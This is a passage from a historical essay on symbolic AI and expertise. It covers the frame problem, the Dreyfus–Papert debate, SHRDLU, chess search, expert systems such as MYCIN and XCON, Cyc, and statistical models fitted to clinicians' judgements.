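|---|---|
| The box is in room 1 | False |
| The box is red | True |
| The stool is in room 1 | True |
| The lamp is on the box | True, unless it fell off |
| The lamp is in room 1 | False, if it stayed on the box |

The robot's program contains the rule that pushing an object into a room puts the object in that room. From this it can deduce that the box is in room 2, but not that the box is still red, because the rule doesn't cover colour. The programmer could add a rule that pushing an object doesn't change its colour, another that pushing one object doesn't move the others, and so on. With 20 kinds of action and 500 kinds of fact, this could take as many as 10,000 rules, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves some fact unchanged.

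STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, used a shortcut. The programmer listed the facts that each action made true or false, and the program left all other facts unchanged. This deals with the colour and the stool. But if the list for pushing mentions only the box, the program will still record the lamp as being in room 1. A further rule could say that whatever rests on an object moves with it, but that rule fails if the lamp is plugged into the wall on a short cord.

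Logicians later found compact ways to state that a fact stays the same unless one of the listed causes of change occurs. Raymond Reiter published a well-known one in 1991. These methods largely solve the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed, as long as somebody can list the causes.

In 1965, before the frame problem had a name, Dreyfus used a bet on a horse race to question how a program could list the facts that might matter. A program can take account of a horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program that examined every such fact would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes lose where an intelligent person would win. Picking additional facts at random would not help, since the program would still need a list to pick from. Dreyfus later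 treated the frame problem as an instance of this difficulty.

Papert replied that people miss such facts too, and he called it the "superhuman human fallacy" to fault a machine for lacking a power that no person has. He was right that a punter who has never heard of the allergy will lose the bet. But if someone mentions the allergy, the punter can see at once that it matters and will ask whether there is any goldenrod near the track. A program that works from a fixed list cannot use that information unless a programmer foresaw facts of that kind. Dreyfus had good grounds for saying that nobody can list in advance everything that may be relevant, but he had not shown that a machine would need such a list to recognise relevance.

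### The block world

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, seemed to show that a symbolic program could use context after all. Users typed instructions in English, and a simulated arm moved coloured blocks and pyramids on a table. When told to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box, the program identified the block that "it" referred to. If told to grasp the pyramid when there were several, it replied that it did not know which one. Users could also define new words, such as "steeple" for a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid.

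The program could do this because its world contained only a few objects on a table. Winograd had decided in advance what could be true of them and what the arm could do, so nothing he had not provided for could turn out to be relevant.

SHRDLU's handling of ownership shows how much Winograd could leave out. Users could tell the program which blocks they owned, and it would label those blocks and answer questions about them correctly. In 1977 Simon observed that the program therefore knew which things somebody owned without understanding what it is to own something. He suggested that it would understand if it could check how the owner had acquired a block, or if it treated requests to move other people's property differently. Dreyfus replied in his 1979 introduction that this would still not be enough, because owning things is connected with buying, lending, stealing and much else that people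 do.

Researchers at MIT called such domains micro-worlds and hoped to work up from them to everyday life. Dreyfus objected that everyday life is not a collection of micro-worlds. People make sense of even a seemingly separate world, such as business or the theatre, through the background they share with everyone else, whereas a closed set of blocks is not connected to anything outside it. Winograd came to accept much of this criticism, and in 1986 he and Fernando Flores published a book that drew on the same philosophers as Dreyfus.

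### Papert's reply

Papert, one of the leaders of AI research at MIT, accused Dreyfus of getting his facts wrong. His main objection was that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none exists, a mistake Papert called the unthinkable fallacy.

His clearest example concerned context. Dreyfus had argued that a computer would go round in circles with an ambiguous sentence: the meaning of each word depends on the others, so it would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert answered with two equations:

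x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, even though one could equally say that nobody can find either number without first knowing the other.

Dreyfus had made a similar claim about chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends partly on whether other pieces are in danger, so he thought a precise definition would send a program into an endless loop. Papert pointed out that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. The factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the calculation ends because the factorial of 0 is 1. Dreyfus had also said that no computer could see a line drawing of a transparent cube as facing first one way and then the other. According to Papert, a program by Adolfo Guzman, which combined ambiguous local clues into an interpretation of a whole scene, would be able to do this after trivial changes.

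Papert's answer succeeds logically, because elements that depend on one another need not form a vicious circle. A computer can solve the equations that relate them, but only after someone has written those equations, and Bar-Hillel worried about where they would all come from. To settle "pen" this way, a programmer in 1968 would have had to write down how toy boxes, playpens and children affect the word's meaning.

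Papert also questioned what it means to say that people use a word such as "game" without following rules. He imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. An observer without a copy of the program will find rules that roughly fit what the computer does, but may never find the exact ones. The observer might well conclude that no program could imitate a computer. Turing made the same point with his program of 1,000 units.

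Papert was just as critical of the claim that the field was stagnating. Dreyfus had relied largely on early papers from an anthology published in 1963. Dreyfus had also mocked a robot for taking minutes to pick up a block, but the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change, and they cut the time by a factor of ten before Dreyfus's paper was in print. Papert thought it absurd to infer the limits of all digital computers from small experiments on the machines of their first decade, many of which had taken less effort than writing a new programming language.

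Papert distinguished four kinds of barrier: a task may be beyond any finite machine, it may be beyond current theory, it may cost too much, or too few talented people may be available to work on it. He believed that intelligence comes from knowledge and operations on it, so an intelligent machine would have to be large, and the main obstacles were money and people. To see the world, for example, a machine would need knowledge of shadows, perspective and which objects will fall over. He allowed that some of this knowledge might be implicit. But in 1968 neither he nor anyone else had a method for giving a machine knowledge on that scale.

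### The chess game of 1967

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later Papert arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his sentence beneath it. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

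That was true of the sentence, but Dreyfus had also placed chess in an area that digital computers could handle only to a small extent, and had said they were probably near that limit. In 1972 he called himself a rank amateur and Mac Hack at best a class C player, a modest tournament standard. He reported that the program had stopped improving and added that this was "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers, so by then he was making a prediction.

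The difficulty he had in mind was the number of possible moves. Papert put the average at about 30 in chess and 7 in draughts, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, gives

30⁶ = 729,000,000 sequences in chess
7⁶ = 117,649 sequences in draughts

Dreyfus had distinguished sharply between chess and draughts because, he claimed, a draughts program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Papert pointed out that simple arithmetic rules this out. Even with only five choices at each turn, there are about 95 trillion sequences, which would take three years to explore at a million a second. The difference between the games is one of degree, which better methods and faster machines can overcome.

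One of those methods was already in use. If a program finds one reply that makes a move worse than another it has already examined, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. This never changes the program's choice. In the best case it cuts the 729 million final positions to about 54,000, because the number the program must examine then grows roughly with the square root of the total.

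In the 1970s the strongest chess programs switched from searching only plausible moves to searching every move to a fixed depth. Progress was still slower than optimists had hoped. David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet several AI researchers in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined up to about 200 million positions a second, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

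Simon's prediction came true thirty years late, and Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do at chess. His account of how people play was more accurate, since nobody believes that Kasparov was unconsciously counting through millions of positions. In place of the human ability to zero in on part of the board, Deep Blue used search and scored thousands of features of a position that its builders had chosen. That was possible because chess has fixed rules, a board that contains everything relevant, and a result that anyone can check.

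### Written rules or digital computers

Dreyfus criticized both programs that follow written rules and digital computers of any kind, and he often treated an argument against one as an argument against both. In 1965 he wrote that significant progress in chess and everyday language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. His reason was that a digital computer can handle only discrete, unambiguous data.

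Papert identified the mistake in this. The symbol x is completely definite, while the number it stands for may be unknown. Similarly, a digital computer can leave the meaning of "pen" open by giving "playpen" a weight of exactly 0.7 and "writing pen" exactly 0.3, then adjusting both as it reads on. Digital computers running language models now interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly and translate ordinary prose well, so the claim about digital computers as such was false.

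Dreyfus came close to seeing this himself when he discussed the biological assumption. He noted that a digital computer could simulate a network of randomly connected neurons, and that such a program would be "in no sense a heuristic program". He used this to show that a digital brain would not vindicate Simon, but it also meant that a digital computer could run a different kind of program from those he was criticising.

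His arguments about written rules have lasted better. The programmers themselves had sorted the essential operations from the inessential ones, SHRDLU worked only where Winograd could list everything relevant, and a grammar does not determine which meaning of "pen" is intended. This is good evidence that people could not write down enough for a program to cope with ordinary life. Dreyfus argued that a program must either fail first or have rules for every exception, which was a real dilemma when people wrote and corrected the rules by hand. A system that generalises from examples can make sense of "The idea is in the pen" at the first attempt, without anyone having written a rule for it.

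## Expert systems and the difficulty of getting rules from experts, 1965 to 1995

Most of the programs Dreyfus criticised were meant as steps towards general intelligence. In 1965, the year of his RAND paper, Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began a narrower project at Stanford University. They built DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from the readings of laboratory instruments, and gave it as much of a chemist's specialised knowledge as they could. It became faster and more accurate than human experts, but only on the few families of molecules for which it had that knowledge.

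Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that a program's power to solve problems comes mainly from its knowledge of the subject, and much less from its general method of reasoning. If so, building a useful program meant finding a specialist and turning the specialist's knowledge into rules. Expert systems put Polanyi's claim to a practical test, because their builders had to get experts to tell what they knew.

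### How the rules were made

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base is a collection of if-then rules about one subject. The inference engine is a general program that decides which rules to apply and when. Because the parts are separate, Feigenbaum's group could remove the rules about infectious diseases from a medical program called MYCIN and reuse the rest for PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests.

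Feigenbaum coined the term "knowledge engineer" for the person who obtained the rules. For PUFF, the engineers worked with a lung specialist in San Francisco through 100 cases, chosen to cover the range of diseases. They turned what the specialist told them into rules, ran the rules on more cases, and went back with the results. The gaps and inconsistencies sometimes surprised the specialist, as did wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules so far. After less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, they had 55 rules, which no textbook contained. On 150 new cases, the program and the specialist agreed about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely their ratings of its severity had to match.

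MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe began as a doctoral project at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections and later meningitis, and recommended drugs. In plain English, one of its rules was:

IF
1. the sample came from the patient's blood, and
2. the organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), and
3. the organism is rod-shaped, and
4. the patient's defences against infection are weakened,

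THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions. To find out whether the organism was *Pseudomonas*, it looked for rules that ended in that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions from other rules or the doctor's answers. When MYCIN requested information, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to apply.

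The 0.6 is a certainty factor, the expert's rating of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. If two rules with certainty factors *a* and *b* both support a conclusion, their combined certainty is

a + b × (1 − a)

If a second rule also points to *Pseudomonas*, with a factor of 0.4, the combined factor is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule's factor of 0.6 leaves a gap of 0.4 below complete certainty, and the second rule closes 40 per cent of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1. However, the formula treats the rules as independent evidence, so two rules that depend on the same fact count it twice.

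MYCIN turned out not to depend much on exact numbers, which seem a lot to ask of experts who find it hard to explain their judgements at all. When William Clancey and Gregory Cooper rounded the system's certainty factors to a much coarser scale, its treatment advice hardly changed.

### MYCIN against the specialists

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford, two less senior doctors and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then judged all ten recommendations for every case, without knowing who had made them or that one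 came from a computer.

| Source of the treatment | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

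MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, too small to show that it was better, but its performance was comparable to that of specialists in these infections. Its 28 unfavourable ratings partly reflect disagreement among the judges. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

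The last column of the table is a thin target because, once a laboratory has identified the organism, checking whether the drugs would have worked against it takes no special judgement. The patients' own doctors scored perfectly on this measure by prescribing generously. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Whether a treatment covers the likely dangers without needless side effects is a thick standard, and the researchers needed eight specialists to judge it.

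The comparison was fair, since everyone worked from the same summaries. But someone had already examined the patients, noticed signs such as a purplish rash, and thought them worth recording. Much of what Polanyi meant by a doctor's tacit skill is used at that stage, which MYCIN did not have to perform.

MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals. Yu and colleagues noted that nobody yet knew whether practising doctors would accept it, what it would cost or what its legal status would be. It also faced practical obstacles that were not faults in the rules it had. It covered only a small part of infectious disease, it needed a computer that few hospitals could afford, and a busy doctor had to sit at a terminal typing answers to its questions.

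### The bottleneck

Feigenbaum wrote in 1977 that acquiring knowledge of the subject was "the bottleneck problem" in building expert systems. Others later called this the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", which became the standard phrase. It is an example of a codification bottleneck, in which a system is limited by how much of their knowledge people can state.

Feigenbaum's explanation sounds like Polanyi's. He wrote that much of what an expert knows is private because the expert is unable to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." But Feigenbaum was much more hopeful than Polanyi about what an observer could find out. He thought a second person could uncover this knowledge by patient analysis, as long as the expert was working on a large number of specific problems.

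Knowledge engineers found that experts were better at correcting a wrong answer than at stating rules from scratch. Randall Davis built the program TEIRESIAS around this finding. When a doctor disagreed with one of MYCIN's diagnoses, TEIRESIAS led the doctor back through the reasoning to the step that had gone wrong and helped to change the rule or add a new one. But the corrections kept coming. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck described experts who agree with a rule and then add that, once you have seen enough patients or rocks, it turns out not to be true. At that point, they wrote, "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

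Rules that were good enough for a program could be poor teaching material. Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach students and found that they left out the reasons. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, but nothing in MYCIN explained that the drug stains growing teeth. A student who knows the reason can remember the rule and see when to break it, such as when the child's life is in danger. MYCIN could apply the rule without the reason, but it could not determine when an exception was justified.

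Feigenbaum made his remark about the bottleneck while describing META-DENDRAL, an attempt to get round it. The program took readings from molecules whose structure chemists already knew and looked for rules about where molecules break apart in the instrument. It started with very general rules, made them more specific, and dropped or revised those that the data contradicted. In some tests it rediscovered rules that chemists had earlier supplied to DENDRAL. For one group of complex molecules, it also found rules that chemists had not fully worked out, and a leading chemistry journal published them. Nobody had to tell the program the rules, but people still decided that they should be about atoms, bonds and breaks, and supplied the molecules of known structure.

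### What people say about their own judgements

Experts might also be wrong about how they reach their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the best-known evidence that people in general are often wrong about this. In one study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and were asked to pick the one of best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, yet none mentioned its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

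In another experiment, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long file on a job applicant. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation between their estimates and the real effects was 0.94. For how much they liked the applicant, it was −0.31, and for sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero.

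People who had not seen the file were asked how such details would affect them. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports and were about as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their judgements usually give a plausible cause rather than look back at what happened in their minds, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one. Critics who reanalysed the job-applicant data disputed this and found signs that the readers had some insight of their own.

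Choosing between identical stockings takes little skill, so the results do not carry over directly to a lung specialist. The closest evidence in the paper is a 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein of studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. It found serious differences between how much weight they said they gave each piece of information and how much it had in their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that where the two did agree, the agreement came from the professionals' training. A clinician who has learned that a certain test score indicates serious illness can repeat this without any insight into how they diagnosed a particular patient.

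This was a danger for knowledge engineers, who might leave an interview with a textbook rule that the expert no longer used. Testing the rules on cases gave them some protection by exposing rules that led to wrong diagnoses. These tests could not reveal whether the specialist reasoned the way the program did, but PUFF only had to reach the right diagnosis. Other researchers avoided interviews and fitted statistical models to experts' past decisions.

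### The five stages

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, thought interviews failed for a deeper reason. In a 1980 report for the US Air Force and their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*, they described how adults acquire skills such as driving.

| Stage | What the person relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognise | Changes gear at a fixed speed |
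| Advanced beginner | Features learned from experience as well | Also listens to the engine |
| Competent | A plan, which determines what to pay attention to | Takes a particular route to save time |
| Proficient | An immediate sense of what matters, followed by a decision | Feels that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | An immediate sense of both what matters and what to do | Slows down without having to decide |

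According to the Dreyfus brothers, experts respond to a situation because it resembles others they have met, and they no longer use rules. Asking them for rules therefore pushes them back to an earlier stage, and they recite what they learned as beginners. The brothers argued that a program built from these rules might become competent but never expert. Their evidence included an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added numbers read to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

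Researchers on expertise accept that experts recognise a great deal at a glance. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put back far more pieces correctly than a beginner if the position came from a real game, but had little or no advantage if the pieces were scattered at random. Simon's explanation was that masters store tens of thousands of familiar patterns, many of them linked to promising moves. On this view, an expert's intuition could be a huge collection of if-then rules that work too fast for the expert to notice.

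Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy have criticised the five-stage model, arguing that there is little evidence for separate stages and that experts continue to reason deliberately as well as intuitively. Evidence from chess supports the second point. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to check grandmasters' games and found more and bigger mistakes in rapid games than in games at the normal pace. Extra thinking time would not help much if experts relied on intuition alone. Kaplan's results show that a master can play well with almost no time to think, but he might have played better with more.

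The claim about interviews does not fit the best expert systems either. No textbook recorded PUFF's rules, so they were not a beginner's rules. A medical student with access to any textbook did far worse than MYCIN. The brothers were probably right about what happens when someone simply asks an expert for rules. The successful projects got further because they showed the expert a case and asked what was wrong with the program's answer.

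### XCON

The most successful commercial expert system, first called R1 and later XCON, grew almost entirely through such corrections. Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different. Someone had to check that the parts would work together, add any that were missing, and work out where each one went. The company had tried to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University used rules instead, and described the work in *The Formative Years* (1981).

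McDermott learned the basics in a few days at the company and took home two manuals. Within about three months' work, he had a program of 250 rules that handled simple orders. He then showed its results on harder orders to the company's experts. Whenever they found a mistake, they explained what was special about the situation, and this usually reminded them of several related points that became rules too. Five months later the program had about 750 rules. He was surprised that the special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

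Six experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Only two would have mattered to the people who normally did the job, because the other ten concerned details those people did not work out in advance. Digital began to use the program regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, and *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports estimated savings of $25 million a year.

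XCON also became expensive to maintain. Over seven years it grew to 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, roughly 60 a week, as the company's products changed. New rules could also interfere with old ones. When several rules applied, the program chose the most specific one, so adding a rule for a special case could stop an older rule from working where it had before. XCON still performed well, but it became so hard to change that Digital designed a new programming language and began to rewrite the system.

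### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who had worked with Feigenbaum at Stanford, thought that expert systems lacked the knowledge that everybody has. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He estimated that it would take about 350 person-years. He expected that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would be able to learn the rest by reading.

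In one demonstration, Cyc searched for photographs by their captions. When asked for a picture of a happy person, it could find one captioned "A man watching his daughter learn to walk". The caption does not mention happiness, so Cyc needed rules stating that parents love their children, that learning to walk is an achievement, and that people are happy when someone they love achieves something. A person would see the connection without being aware of using these rules.

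Lenat's staff soon found that such statements are rarely true everywhere. For example, vampires do not exist in the real world, but in fiction Dracula is a vampire. The staff divided the knowledge base into contexts so that each statement could hold in its own. This dealt with the contradiction, but somebody still had to define the contexts and decide which facts belonged in each. Dreyfus had predicted this kind of difficulty when he argued that the meaning of a fact depends on the situation.

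By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years of work and entered about a million statements. It then continued for decades as a company, Cycorp. Yuxi Liu, who published a history of Cyc in 2025, put the total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cycorp found customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where researchers used Cyc to search medical records. But Cyc never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading, and it never showed the general common sense Lenat wanted.

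People can state an enormous number of everyday facts, so at least some common sense can be put into words. Lenat had set a target for when Cyc would begin to teach itself, and the project took several times the planned effort without reaching it. Although he could always reply that Cyc needed more statements, the missed target is strong evidence against writing common sense by hand as a practical method.

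### Why expert systems declined

Expert systems became a fashionable business in the 1980s. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) already contrasted unrealistic expectations with the results of actual projects. The boom was over by the early 1990s, and people have blamed the hardware market, tacit knowledge, brittleness and the cost of maintenance.

Many expert systems ran on computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose computers became fast enough to do the same work. This ruined several of the companies that had promoted expert systems. But the collapse cannot explain XCON's problems, because XCON ran on Digital's ordinary computers and still became hard to maintain. If hardware had been the main problem, cheaper machines should have helped expert systems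 spread.

MYCIN, PUFF and XCON did not compare badly with experts in their own fields, as they should have if the main problem was that experts could not state what they knew. Brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail as soon as a case falls outside its rules, better explains their problems. In 1984 John McCarthy imagined telling MYCIN about a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. He wrote that it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and that the patient would probably die long before the treatment ended. Cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, a fact that any doctor knows but that was missing from MYCIN's rules. Still, brittleness alone would not make people give up a program that worked on the cases it was built for, as long as someone sensible checked the results.

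The most direct evidence is a survey that T. Grandon Gill published in 1995. He followed up commercial expert systems from the early and middle 1980s and found that only about a third were still in active use. Most of the others had been dropped because users had not accepted them, the people who built them had left, nobody had properly taken over their maintenance, or the company had turned to other things, rather than because of technical or economic failure. This suggests that working systems disappeared mainly because of problems with maintenance and management. XCON shows how maintenance can be a codification problem even when none of the knowledge is tacit. Digital's engineers could say exactly how a new part fitted into a computer, but someone had to write it down again every time the products changed.

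Gill's survey could only cover finished systems, and builders chose their subjects carefully. McDermott nearly started with an older line of Digital computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many parts as the line he chose and more ambiguous rules for combining them. He believed that if he had, the company would probably never have adopted his program. Tacit knowledge may therefore have limited expert systems mostly by keeping them out of fields where nobody could get enough clear rules to start building one.

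## Models fitted to experts' decisions, 1954 to 1990

Knowledge engineers needed specialists to explain their reasoning, at least well enough to say what was wrong with a program's answer. Psychologists had a method that required no such explanation. They collected records of past cases, including either the outcome or an expert's decision, and fitted a formula to them.

Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, started a long controversy about such formulas with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared the formulas' forecasts of matters such as academic success and the risk of violence with those of experts, mostly clinical psychologists. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information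 the experts had.

Later studies mostly had similar results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. The formulas were substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts seldom did better than the formulas. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that they did so in no more than 5 per cent of 136 studies. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate. Even that is a problem for the view that experts depend on knowledge nobody can write down, because the formula can be written on one line.

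The finding covers only some of what experts do, and does not extend to, for example, a psychologist deciding what to say next to a patient. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that the problems Meehl studied have a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data, and that researchers score the predictions only on average.

### Formulas fitted to the clinicians themselves

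Most of the formulas Meehl reviewed came from records of real outcomes, so they could contain knowledge that no clinician had. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg instead fitted formulas to clinicians' own judgements.

His data came from a study by Meehl of 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, whose doctors had diagnosed them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each patient had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that gives scores on 11 scales. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate each patient from these scores, from least to most psychotic. He chose this task because clinicians believed that the meaning of the scores lay in their overall pattern. If they were right, a formula that added up the separate scores should do badly.

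For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the 11 weights that best predicted that psychologist's ratings:

predicted rating = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁

Each x is a patient's score on one scale and each w is that scale's weight. Goldberg used the true diagnoses only after this calculation, to check both the psychologists and their models.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated 0.31. Both correlations were low and the difference was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of comparisons. A simpler formula, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others, had a correlation of 0.44, compared with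 0.39 for the best of the 29 psychologists.

### Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

Goldberg argued that a formula fitted to somebody's judgements could be better than the judgements themselves because people are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same case differently on another day, whereas a formula always gives the same case the same rating.

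Write each judgement as

J = S + E

where S is a stable weighting of the cues and E is random error, unrelated to the cues or to the outcome. Suppose that S has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and that E has a variance of 0.5. The two variances add up, so J has a variance of 1.5. The error spreads the judgements out without bringing them any closer to the outcome, and their correlation with it falls to

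0.50 × √(1/1.5) ≈ 0.41

If researchers fit a formula to enough of these judgements, the errors in the individual judgements cancel out and the formula comes close to S. Its predictions then correlate with the outcome at about 0.50.

Averaging several people's judgments has a similar effect. If ten judges share the same weighting but make independent errors, their average judgment has an error variance of 0.05 and a correlation with the outcome of about 0.49.

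Neither method removes mistakes that the judges share. If all the judges give too much weight to the same misleading cue, the formula will too. Reward models have the same limitation because they are also models of judges.

A human judge may also know something that a weighted sum leaves out, such as that a high score on one scale matters only when another is low. Goldberg's figures allow an estimate of how much this helped. The typical psychologist's weighting, applied perfectly, would have had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses. The psychologists' ratings followed that weighting only loosely, so it contributed about 0.24. Whatever they saw beyond the weighting added a little under 0.05, bringing the total to the observed 0.28. Their sense of the overall pattern therefore improved their accuracy somewhat, but their inconsistency reduced it by more.

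The average of all 29 psychologists' judgments supports this reading. It had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than the 0.33 of a weighted sum fitted to it. Averaging had removed most of the random error and kept the insight the psychologists shared. The weighted sum missed part of that insight, which a more complicated formula might have captured.

### Almost any weights will do

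Goldberg's result could mean that the models had extracted a hidden skill from the psychologists' ratings. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested this with Bernard Corrigan by comparing models of judges with formulas that had random weights. They made 10,000 of these formulas for each of five studies, fixing only the direction of each cue, such as whether a higher test score should raise or lower the prediction. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally.

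Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the average correlations with the correct answer:

| What people judged | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
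| The same students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, in every study except the last. Most of the models' accuracy therefore came from the choice of cues and the direction of each cue's effect, which an expert can usually state. There is little evidence in these figures that the experts used a subtle weighting they could not describe.

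Weights matter so little because formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. For example, if two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. The correlation between the formulas is therefore 4/5, or 0.80, and it is higher if the cues tend to rise and fall together.

Fitting weights to outcomes can make predictions worse when there are few cases, because the weights then reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes advised having at least 15 or 20 cases for each cue. The study of grades had 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students for each cue, and equal weights did better than fitted ones. Fitted weights did better in Goldberg's study, which had 78 patients for each cue.

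The figure of 0.19 for the professors' ratings is uncertain. It compares an admissions committee's opinions of applicants with professors' later opinions of them, but Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students because the committee had kept changing its rating scale. The data also covered only admitted students, so nobody could know how the rejected applicants would have done.

The experiment with ellipses was a cleaner test. Experimenters calculated each ellipse's value from its size, shape and shade of grey, using a formula that multiplied these features together in pairs. People guessed the value and then learned the right answer. They became good at it, but a weighted sum of the features, fitted to their guesses, was more accurate than they were, even though the true formula was not a weighted sum.

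Dawes knew of one published study in which models fitted to experts' decisions did not outperform the experts. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 per cent of the time, and the models fitted to their predictions about 72 per cent. Goldberg noticed that some of the ratios had a few extreme values, so he rescaled those ratios and fitted the models again. This time, 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than the officers they were fitted to. A formula's accuracy can depend heavily on someone first putting the cues into a suitable form.

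### Learning soybean diseases from examples

Weighted sums differ greatly from the if-then rules of an expert system. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published a direct comparison of rules stated by experts with rules that a program had derived from the experts' decisions. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes both sets of rules and the system that used them.

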